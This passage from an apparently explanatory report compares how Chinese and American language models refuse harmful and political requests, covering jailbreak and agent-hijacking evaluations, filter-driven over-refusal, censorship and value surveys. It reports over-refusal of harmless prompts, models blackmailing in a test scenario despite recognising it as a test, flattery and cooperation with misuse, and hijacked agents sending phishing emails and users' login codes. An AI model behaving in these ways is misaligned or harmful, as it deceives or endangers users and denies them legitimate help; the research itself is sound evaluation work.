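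The team also ran an automated behavioural audit. K2.5 scored substantially worse than both American models on misaligned behaviour, flattering users, obeying harmful instructions from deployers, and cooperating with misuse. Clark sees the widest divergence in these results and calls it an east-west divide. He co-founded Anthropic, which made one of the comparison models, and some of the researchers came from its fellowship programme. The team still found K2.5 safer than its Chinese rival, DeepSeek V3.2.

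K2.5's refusals were also easy to remove. An expert spent about ten hours and less than $500 of computing on further training, which cut the model's refusals on HarmBench from 100 percent to 5 percent and left nearly all of its abilities intact. The retrained model gave detailed instructions for building bombs and making chemical weapons. This may suggest that Moonshot's safety tuning was shallow, but outsiders can't run the same experiment on GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 because their makers have not released the weights.

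The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, found a similar split in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. But it refused none of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model receives a vulnerable version of the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

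GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. CAISI staff scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as dangerous.

CAISI attributes the cyber results to GLM-5.2's safeguards depending partly on overtly malicious framing. This could also explain K2.5's results, since most HarmBench requests are blatant, whereas a technical question about a virus can look like a homework question. Refusals may therefore depend on whether the user states a bad purpose, rather than on whether the subject is familiar or specialised. To tell which matters, a tester would have to ask the same technical question with and without a stated bad purpose.

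### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

A model can refuse a direct request and still comply with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around its refusals. In 2025, CAISI measured this for three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and compared them with American models from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) and Anthropic (Opus 4). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarized the evaluation in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which gives two results that are easy to confuse.

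R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The other result concerns agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

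The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* applies the twelvefold figure to jailbreaking, but the figure is for hijacking. Although the jailbreaking ratio is also nearly 12 (94 divided by 8), the two tests measure different faults. In a hijacking, the user asks for something harmless and a stranger supplies the dangerous instruction. A model that follows that instruction has failed to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's, whereas a jailbroken model has failed to refuse a dangerous request from its own user.

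Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, breaks both results down further. DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreaks, depending on the subject, compared with 5 to 12 percent for the American models. In one of the hijacking tests, R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's filters did not affect the results.

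The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump directed CAISI to study Chinese models in his AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The measurements cover only one Chinese company's models, though the political purpose is no reason to distrust them.

Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells software for governing AI, tested models from four Chinese developers with about 300 prompts per model. *Chinese AI Models Are Rising Fast. Should You Trust Them?* (Kerravala, 2025) reported the results in November 2025. The figures in the table come from Holistic AI's *What We Learned from Red Teaming the Latest Open Source Generative AI*.

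| Model | Developer's country | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | United States | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | United States | over 99% | 97% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | China | over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | China | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | China | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | China | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | China | 81% | 42% |

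The Chinese models varied too much for an average to describe any of them well. MiniMax M2, from a Shanghai company, matched the best American models on both measures. The other Chinese models trailed, some badly, and the two Qwen models, from the same company, scored 52 points apart on jailbreaks.

Holistic AI sells governance software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are usable with the right software. The scores also reward caution of any kind, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Results also depend heavily on which jailbreaks are used. Holistic AI found that one DeepSeek model resisted 87 percent of jailbreaks, weeks after CAISI reported that an earlier one complied with 94 percent of malicious requests. DeepSeek may have improved its safety tuning between the two models, or CAISI may have used a more effective jailbreak.

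By mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was also hard to jailbreak. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. Public hijacking attacks never succeeded against it either, but the closed American models resisted longer than GLM-5.2 when an automated system devised new attacks for each model.

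### Filters and over-refusal

Many of these comparisons test Chinese models without added filters and American models with them. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights with no added safeguards, as a company hosting its own copy might, but used the American models through their makers' services, which include filters. This fairly represents what each kind of customer gets, but it can't show how much of the American lead on biology comes from the models themselves rather than their filters.

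*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a one-person audit, shows the size of this effect. It tested which requests K3 would refuse, shortly after *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured the model's cyberattack capabilities. Agarwal accessed K3 through both Moonshot's own service and Together, an American company that hosts the official weights without a filter. The prompts came from XSTest, a public test that pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process.

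When run from its unfiltered weights, K3 refused 86.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and 4 percent of the harmless ones. Through Moonshot's service, the figures were 98 percent and 70 percent. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, but most of the harmless prompts got an empty reply, which suggests that the service's filter blocked them. K3's over-refusal therefore comes mostly from Moonshot's servers, and an American company that downloads the weights gets a model that rarely refuses harmless requests.

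American filters can also be indiscriminate. Agarwal gave several models 1,273 multiple-choice questions that test biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Moonshot's filter blocked 93 percent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's provider blocked 757, or 59 percent. This resemblance comes from the companies' filters, so downloaded weights or collected outputs can't easily explain it. Moonshot may have imitated American practice, or both companies may have decided separately that wrongly blocking a biology student is less harmful than helping a poisoner.

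### The wording of refusals

Two developers could agree on what their models should refuse and still have them refuse in quite different ways, because an apology, a lecture and a simple "no" protect the public equally well.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies models' refusals using theories of how people refuse each other. The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts in 14 categories to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba, for a total of 3,200 exchanges. They checked GPT-5.5's labelling against 100 hand-labelled examples, then used it to label the replies. The labels recorded whether the model complied, what reason it gave if it refused, and which phrases softened or hardened the refusal.

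The models declined 77 percent of the prompts. They called the request wrong, harmful or illegal in 70 percent of those refusals, cited a policy or rule in only 6 percent, and gave no reason in 23 percent. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. More than half offered help with something else, and 39 percent supplied a safer form of help.

Alibaba's Qwen3, the only Chinese model family in the main analysis, gave reasons for refusing that resemble those of recent American models. Qwen3-32B appealed to ethics in 75 percent of its refusals, or 83 percent when it reasoned before answering, compared with 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. By contrast, OpenAI's older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, and two older Llama models also mostly gave none.

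Apologies show no such pattern. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals in early 2024 and in 4 percent or fewer by early 2026. Qwen3-32B apologised in 61 percent and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 14 percent. If Alibaba had copied its refusals from a single American model, the two sizes should have apologised at roughly the same rate. Li and colleagues suspect that such differences come from how developers train each model.

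These results cover only dangerous requests. DeepSeek's R1 usually deflected political questions instead of refusing them openly, so a Chinese developer's model may not decline questions about Tiananmen the same way it declines questions about bombs.

### Three explanations for the same results

Training on American models' answers could produce most of this pattern. A Chinese model trained on answers from Claude or GPT would learn to refuse blatant requests, because American models respond to those with a few sentences of refusal that it can copy. It would learn fewer refusals on specialised biology if an American filter stopped those questions before the American model wrote anything. It could also learn to appeal to ethics from the American answers. But these are ordinary features of refusals, and any developer who trained a model to explain its refusals might arrive at them independently.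 None of these tests found a Chinese model repeating a phrase peculiar to one American company.

We would expect much the same results if developers were training their models to do well on shared public benchmarks. HarmBench is public, its scores appear in comparisons that customers read, and a developer can train a model until it refuses every item. CAISI's biology questions are private, so nobody outside CAISI can train a model on them. Public benchmarks can also discourage refusal. ExploitBench awards points for building a working attack, so a model that refuses scores nothing.

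Agarwal's audit provides some evidence that models are familiar with the public tests. It included an invented scenario in which a model can resort to blackmail. Agarwal read 100 of K3's responses by hand, and every one stated that the model was being tested. Of these, 42 quoted the name of the test and 53 named Anthropic, whose researchers devised it, so K3's training text evidently included something written about the test. In the unfiltered set-up, K3 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in 91 percent of runs but still resorted to blackmail in 22 to 26 percent.

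GLM-5.2 also refused most of CAISI's 30 private cyber requests, which weakens the explanation that its refusals come from training towards public benchmarks. The result does not rule this explanation out, because a model trained on public examples of malicious requests may also recognise new ones.

The third explanation is capability, though the tests of lying for a reward only partly supported it. K2.5 was more capable than DeepSeek V3.2 and had less severe safety problems. Clark takes this as support for the idea that "dumber models are less safe" and that smarter ones drift towards "more superficial safety". A more capable model might better learn what its developers want from a refusal, whichever country they work in. "Superficial" fits the evidence rather well, because K2.5 refuses whatever looks dangerous but behaves worse where the danger is harder to see.

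The same evaluation, however, provides the best evidence against a simple link between capability and refusal. K2.5 had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it refused far less on the subjects where those abilities matter. In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, complied least often, at 8 percent, while Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, a much stronger model, complied most often, at 38 percent. In Agarwal's blackmail scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, resorted to blackmail in 98 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o, released two years earlier. Capability may help a model refuse well once its developer has decided that it should, but it doesn't seem to determine that decision.

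A comparison at a single point in time can't show which explanation is right. The more capable Chinese models are also newer, so their developers have had longer to collect American outputs and practise on public benchmarks. Capability, use of American outputs and benchmark practice therefore increase together, and each leads to a model that refuses HarmBench requests. The comparison also covers only a handful of developers, so a single outlier such as MiniMax M2 can support almost any theory.

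### Testing successive generations

Researchers should be able to use timing to tell the causes apart. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stopped routinely apologizing between early 2024 and early 2026. If Chinese developers train on those models' outputs, apologies should also decline in Chinese models about a generation later, and decline most in models trained on the most recent answers. If apologies declined first in Qwen or Kimi, American models were not the source of the change.

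Researchers could test the influence of public benchmarks by pairing each public set of requests with a private one. A new model that improves only on the public set was probably trained on it. They could test the influence of capability by comparing large and small models that one developer released at the same time and with similar safety tuning. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that the two sizes of Llama refused in almost the same style, while the two sizes of Qwen3 did not.

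Some organisations already repeat their tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on evaluations since November 2023, shows that models went from completing about a tenth of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 to completing half. Those results measure ability, and tracking refusals over time would require the same repeated testing. In May 2026, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, reported that the group's monitoring showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This resembles Kimi K2.5's mixture of good refusals and poor audit scores, though a trend across many developers can't show who learned from whom.

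The results published so far don't show a trend over time. For Moonshot, Holistic AI found 81 percent safe responses from Kimi K2, Yong and colleagues found 100 percent refusal from K2.5, and Agarwal found 86.5 percent from K3's weights. Each test used different prompts, so the results don't show whether Moonshot's models became stricter and then laxer, or stayed the same.

The gap is easier to fill for Chinese models with open weights. Old versions of Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek remain available to anyone who kept a copy, so a researcher could test every generation in one week with the same prompts and settings and no filters. For American models, the hosting companies control access to older versions. Li and colleagues needed Anthropic's permission to include Claude Opus 3, the earliest Anthropic model in their study.

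## Comparative tests: politics and moral values

Chinese and American models refuse many of the same requests about weapons and cybercrime. Refusals on topics that are politically sensitive in China are a better test of whether norms spread, because they have few plausible origins elsewhere. If cross-border use spread political norms, these refusals should be appearing in American models, or fading from Chinese models trained on American outputs. Researchers have seen little sign of them in American models and only mixed signs that they are fading from Chinese ones. But in surveys about right and wrong, Chinese and American models give similar answers, and both answer more like Americans than like Chinese people.

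### Refusals by country of origin

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

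When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan declined 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model declined more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

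Weaker technology could also cause refusals and errors, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss or look up. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions. When they repeated the questions in English, every model refused somewhat less often, but the language mattered far less than the model's origin. If Chinese training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed more of the gap.

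ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that regulation causes the refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. Seven of their nine models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products.

### The same request with different cities

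Liu and colleagues tested newer models and showed how fragile a comparison of averages can be. They gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and military coups, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8 percent of the political requests and the American models 64.7 percent. That gap of 24.1 points compares with 5.7 points on the non-political requests, so it was 18.4 points wider than the Chinese models' general caution would predict.

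With eight models, however, the 18.4-point difference could easily be due to chance. There are 70 ways to split eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produce a difference at least as large. The result also depends heavily on two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Without them, the difference is minus 0.9 points.

The team's main experiment avoids this problem by comparing each model's responses to requests that differ only in whether they are set in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns. The 216 requests were written as if from an ordinary citizen. All were lawful and peaceful, and they covered 18 topics such as pensions and election procedures. A model that is generally overcautious or bad at the task should do equally badly on all three versions, so any difference must come from the setting.

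When the request named a Canadian city, for example, Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for organising a petition. When it named Chinese cities, Kimi declined and pointed the user to officially approved channels. Across the four Chinese models, the refusal rate was 86.1 percent for China, 24.0 percent for foreign countries and 28.5 percent for the invented towns. Place names in general therefore don't trigger the refusals.

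In some requests the citizen wanted to organise other people, and in others only to research and write alone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors tolerate much criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. The last column of the table shows how much more often models refused when the request involved organising.

| Model | Refused, set in China | Refused, set abroad | Effect of organising others |
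|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |
| Four American models, average | 22.9% | 0.0% | +14.5 points |

On average, the Chinese models refused 32.6 percent of the solitary tasks and 59.7 percent of the organising ones. Even when the user supported a government policy, they refused 53.7 percent of requests to organise people in favour of it, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to write in favour of it. This resembles the pattern on social media, but the models distinguish less sharply than the censors between criticism and mobilisation, because they also refused 42 percent of requests to write criticism without organising anyone. Yet when asked, three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as involving no mobilisation 95 percent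 of the time.

The evidence on organising is weaker than the evidence on place. Models also refused slightly more often, by 8 points, when someone wanted to organise a charity book drive. Politics added a further 18.8 points to this effect, a result that is statistically significant on one test but not on another that allows for the sample of only four models. DeepSeek didn't show the added effect. Chinese developers evidently respond to the same political pressure by building models that refuse quite differently, so there may be no single Chinese convention for foreign adopters to pick up.

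### Caution in American models

The American models in the table also treated China differently, refusing 22.9 percent of requests set there and none set in foreign democracies. The details suggest that this difference has a cause other than the spread of Chinese refusals, although such a spread would probably produce the same pattern.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found the same caution about other governments. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising national leaders. On average, the models refused 14 percent of the time for countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of the time for countries with restrictive laws. For example, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it declined to criticise the king.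 Some models declined to write about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump.

American models' refusal to criticise the king of Thailand probably comes from caution wherever criticism is dangerous or illegal, rather than from the influence of Chinese models. The results from Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. For American models, the effect of organising was about 7 points when the citizen supported the government and about 22 when the citizen opposed it, which is when a real person would be at risk. For Chinese models, the effect was large in both cases. The Oversight Board says it can't determine the cause of the refusals, and a model's stated reasons for refusing are not reliable evidence of the cause.

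American models seldom show this caution when the user only wants an answer. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, screened 46 models with 32 provocative and neutral questions about China, each paired with one about a comparable Western event, such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. Of the 38 models that gave usable results, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, censoring the Chinese questions 74 percentage points more often than the Western ones. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta treated both sets about equally.

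Amazon's Nova was the clear exception among Western models, with a gap of 38 points. It is the best candidate in these tests for an American product that has picked up Chinese refusals, but nobody has traced the source of its refusals. Frank suggests that Nova's training data may be responsible.

Some Chinese models, however, showed little or no gap: 9 points for Kimi K2 and zero for MiniMax. Perhaps their developers never trained in strong refusals, or training on the outputs of foreign models weakened them. These results should also be read with caution. A first round with only eight questions had put Kimi K2's gap at 88 points. Liu and colleagues also found that the later Kimi K2.6 refused most requests for help with political activity in China, so a model that explains what happened at Tiananmen may still decline to help with a petition in Beijing.

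### Deflection and the language of the question

Liu and colleagues also ran a translated version of their experiment on the Chinese models. The effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points instead of 27, but the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 points to 18.

The models deflected more in Chinese, which is part of the explanation. In Chinese, 23 percent of their answers on politics neither refused nor really helped, for example because they hedged heavily or steered the user towards official channels, compared with only 2 percent in English. Counting these answers as refusals widens the Chinese-language gap to 32 points, still only about half of the English one. An American company that tests a Chinese model only in English would therefore see its refusals but could miss how often it deflects in Chinese.

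Newer models may not refuse at all. Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's downloadable Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese. He then had Google's Gemini rate how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average rating of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
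| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on the matching Western questions. The test used sixteen questions and an AI judge, so small differences in score aren't reliable, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short scripts that came close to refusals. But the direction of the result matters for tracking transfer, because a falling refusal rate doesn't mean that Qwen is becoming more like an American model if Alibaba is replacing refusals with slanted answers.

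Other Chinese models didn't follow the official line so closely. GLM-4-9B is an open model from the company now called Z.ai. Human reviewers judged 88 percent of its answers accurate and none propaganda. They judged 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers accurate and 94 percent propaganda. For an American developer, choosing between two Chinese models may therefore matter as much as choosing between a Chinese model and an American one.

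### Blocking that stays with the service

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, measured how much Chinese chatbots block in the serving layer. In March 2025 they recorded the data passing between their browser and five services. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each.

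The recordings show that when the team asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping and the server sent it to the browser. But the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. A filter hid the answer after the model wrote it, so the model's weights did not prevent it from answering.

Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Some blocks came before the model could answer, others after a web search or while it was writing. For Kimi at least, most of the visible refusals came from the filter. It made 384 blocks, 203 of which interrupted an answer, while the team noticed only eight short refusals written by the model itself. Those eight aren't a fair measure of the model's own restraint, because the filter stopped some questions before they reached the model and the team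 did not systematically count slanted answers.

Language also affects which questions the filters block. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese before the model could answer, but they blocked a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory in English and usually answered them in Chinese.

The filters also apply to users outside China. Ablove and colleagues found the same pattern of blocking when they connected from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan.

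Such filters affect how the other studies should be read. Liu and colleagues counted a provider's blocks as refusals, and Pan and Xu queried most models through company APIs. Their percentages describe what users of those services encounter, and may overstate how much of this behavior a downloaded model would carry abroad. Frank's results for Qwen's open weights show that some political tuning does remain in the downloaded model, mostly as slanted answers.

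### Moral surveys

Chinese and Western models might share most of their values, with political refusals as a small local addition. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that people in both countries had already answered.

The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, asks respondents how well each of 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describes them. The second is a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable actions such as divorce, casual sex and the death penalty are. Each model answered every question 20 times in each language. The team compared the models' answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people for the first, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans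 for the second.

To compare a model with a person, the team used cosine similarity, which measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall on the same questions. Suppose a model and two people rate how justifiable three actions are:

| | Divorce | Casual sex | Hitting children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 9 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Person A | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Person B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

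Some people give high ratings to everything, so the first step is to subtract each respondent's average from their ratings. The model's ratings become (4, 0, −4), Person A's (3, 1, −4) and Person B's (2, −2, 0). The next step is to multiply the model's adjusted rating by the person's for each action and add up the products. For Person A that gives 12 + 0 + 16 = 28, and for Person B 8 + 0 + 0 = 8.

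The final step is to divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The model's length is √32, Person A's is √26 and Person B's is √8. The model's similarity to Person A is 28 ÷ (√32 × √26), or about 0.97, and its similarity to Person B is 8 ÷ (√32 × √8), or 0.5. A score of 1 means the same pattern of judgements, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite patterns, so the model in this example is much closer to Person A.

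All 20 models answered both surveys more like the American respondents than like the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese people was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models (roughly 0.285) than for American ones (roughly 0.315). On the moral foundations survey, the gap showed no detectable difference between Chinese and American models. The team matched languages, comparing Chinese people with the models' answers in Chinese, so the gap doesn't come from questioning the models only in English.

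Telling a model that it was Chinese, or questioning it in Chinese, moved its answers a little towards those of Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, each changed the similarity by about 0.04.

On the moral foundations survey, the models leaned American because of the statements about care, which they and Americans rated much higher than Chinese people did. On the World Values Survey, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese people were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits dishonestly. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

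The moral foundations survey distinguishes Chinese from American respondents rather poorly. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the models leaned towards Americans far more strongly. The World Values Survey separates the two populations better, but five models, including GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5, repeatedly refused some of its questions, so Haslett and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

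The models agree on private morality but differ on public figures. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. Favourability varied with the language of the question and between models from China, Russia, Arabic countries and the West. Chinese models aimed at domestic users also differed from those aimed at an international market.

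### Chinese state media in American models

American models have absorbed some Chinese political content without any developer borrowing a Chinese model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced how text that the Chinese government had scripted or selected reaches these models.

The team first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with state-coordinated news, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was almost 24 percent among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

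Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so the team tested it indirectly by giving models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media and asking for the rest. Commercial models from both companies completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained Meta's Llama 2 further on different kinds of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. With more training on scripted articles, the model went from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese and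 other languages with related writing systems, but it also appeared in English.

The commercial models showed a matching difference between languages. The team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language, and had people choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75 percent of the time. On questions that didn't concern China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. In a similar test with an AI judge, the figures for questions about China were 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus.

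People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China regardless of state media, so Waight and colleagues looked for a wider pattern across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government in the country's own language compared with English. They concede that no single study is conclusive, and that adding articles to a finished model only approximates how companies train one.

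If an American product praises Chinese institutions when asked in Chinese, that alone doesn't show transfer between developers. The product may have inherited the tendency from Qwen's weights, or an entirely American model may have learned it from the open web.

### Shared values or shared reading

The American lean of Chinese models could also come from their training text. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. A Chinese developer who needs trillions of words will use much of it, and the model will pick up its writers' views on divorce and casual sex. The experiment with Llama 2 makes this more plausible, since it shows that training on text alone can change the opinions a model expresses.

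In the same experiment, though, text had the most influence in the language it was written in, so Chinese models answering in Chinese should have sounded much more Chinese, but they barely did. Perhaps the people who write on the Chinese internet differ from those who answer surveys, or English text dominates a model's moral judgements in every language.

Safety tuning is the other main possible explanation, and in this case a norm may have crossed the border. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that researchers at Anthropic set out in 2021. Haslett and colleagues point out that avoiding harm is the counterpart of care, the one moral foundation that accounts for the American lean on that survey. A Chinese developer that adopted harmlessness as a goal, whether from published research or by copying competitors, would have adopted part of an American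 safety norm. Safety tuning explains the World Values Survey results less well, because training a model to avoid harm would not obviously make its answers more approving of casual sex.

Chinese developers may also have copied these values by training their models on American models' answers. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but they can't test it with their surveys. Copying wouldn't explain where the American models got their values, which most likely came from the same English text.

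Haslett and colleagues discuss an earlier study, from 2024, which found that two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist values and two American models expressed individualist ones. If Chinese models have since become more American, English text can't be the whole explanation, because it was available all along. But the two studies used different methods, and the earlier one compared models with only 30 Chinese students. Baichuan2, a Chinese model from 2023, also already leaned American on the newer surveys, which is evidence against a recent shift.

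The contrast between politics and private morality makes sense if developers mostly keep whatever values their data and methods produce, and change them where the law requires it. China's rules require "core socialist values" in general, but regulators' audits have concentrated on politically sensitive questions, according to a Carnegie Endowment account that Pan and Xu quote. A company with limited time will train its model on questions about Tiananmen before questions about divorce. Haslett and colleagues also think Chinese companies are more likely to have inherited the American lean than to have chosen it.

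Researchers could narrow down the cause by comparing the pretrained and tuned versions of the same model, since several Chinese developers publish both. If the pretrained version already favours American answers, the lean came mainly from the text it was trained on. If the lean appears only after tuning, the developer's tuning caused it, and researchers would next need to find out whether the developer followed a published method or trained on answers from another company's model.

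## Controlled experiments: what passes from teacher to student

Outsiders can rarely see what a company trained its model on. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the teacher, the student and the training prompts, so they can vary one at a time and see how the student's refusals change. Most of these experiments use small models and far less data than a commercial developer would. They show fairly consistently that a student learns refusals easily when its training data contains them. Refusals seldom pass from an unrelated teacher when the data contains none, though the student's own refusals may still change.

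### What distillation trains a student to do

In the simplest form of distillation, a training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's saved answers as probable as possible. If x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer, and q(y | x) is the probability that the student gives exactly that answer, the program maximises

log q(y₁ | x₁) + log q(y₂ | x₂) + … + log q(yₙ | xₙ)

where n is the number of saved exchanges. A refusal counts like any other answer. If the student gives the teacher's refusal a probability of 0.1, that term is about −2.3. Raising the probability to 0.9 brings the term up to about −0.1, so training pushes the student towards refusing.

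The sum includes terms only for prompts that the developer sent. The student's response to any other prompt depends on its earlier training and on generalisation, meaning how far training on some prompts changes its answers to others.

A developer that can run the teacher model can train the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, as well as on the tokens it chose. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, give equal weight to matching those probabilities and to reproducing the answers in an existing dataset. An American company can get the probabilities from a Chinese model it has downloaded, but a Chinese company that collects answers from a closed American model usually has only the text.

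### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 exchanges from a teacher, including 2,000 refusals, all in reply to questions about explosives. The teacher answered another 100 questions about explosives, and the student cannot distinguish these questions from the ones the teacher refused.

If r is the student's probability of refusing such a question, the relevant part of the sum is 2,000 log r + 100 log(1 − r), which is largest when r = 2,000 ÷ 2,100, or about 95 percent. The developer could also delete the refusals or every question about explosives.

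| What the developer keeps | Exchanges | Explosives questions refused | Refusal rate that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | 2,000 of 2,100 | 95% |
| Everything except the refusals | 98,000 | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| No questions about explosives | 97,900 | none asked | not determined |

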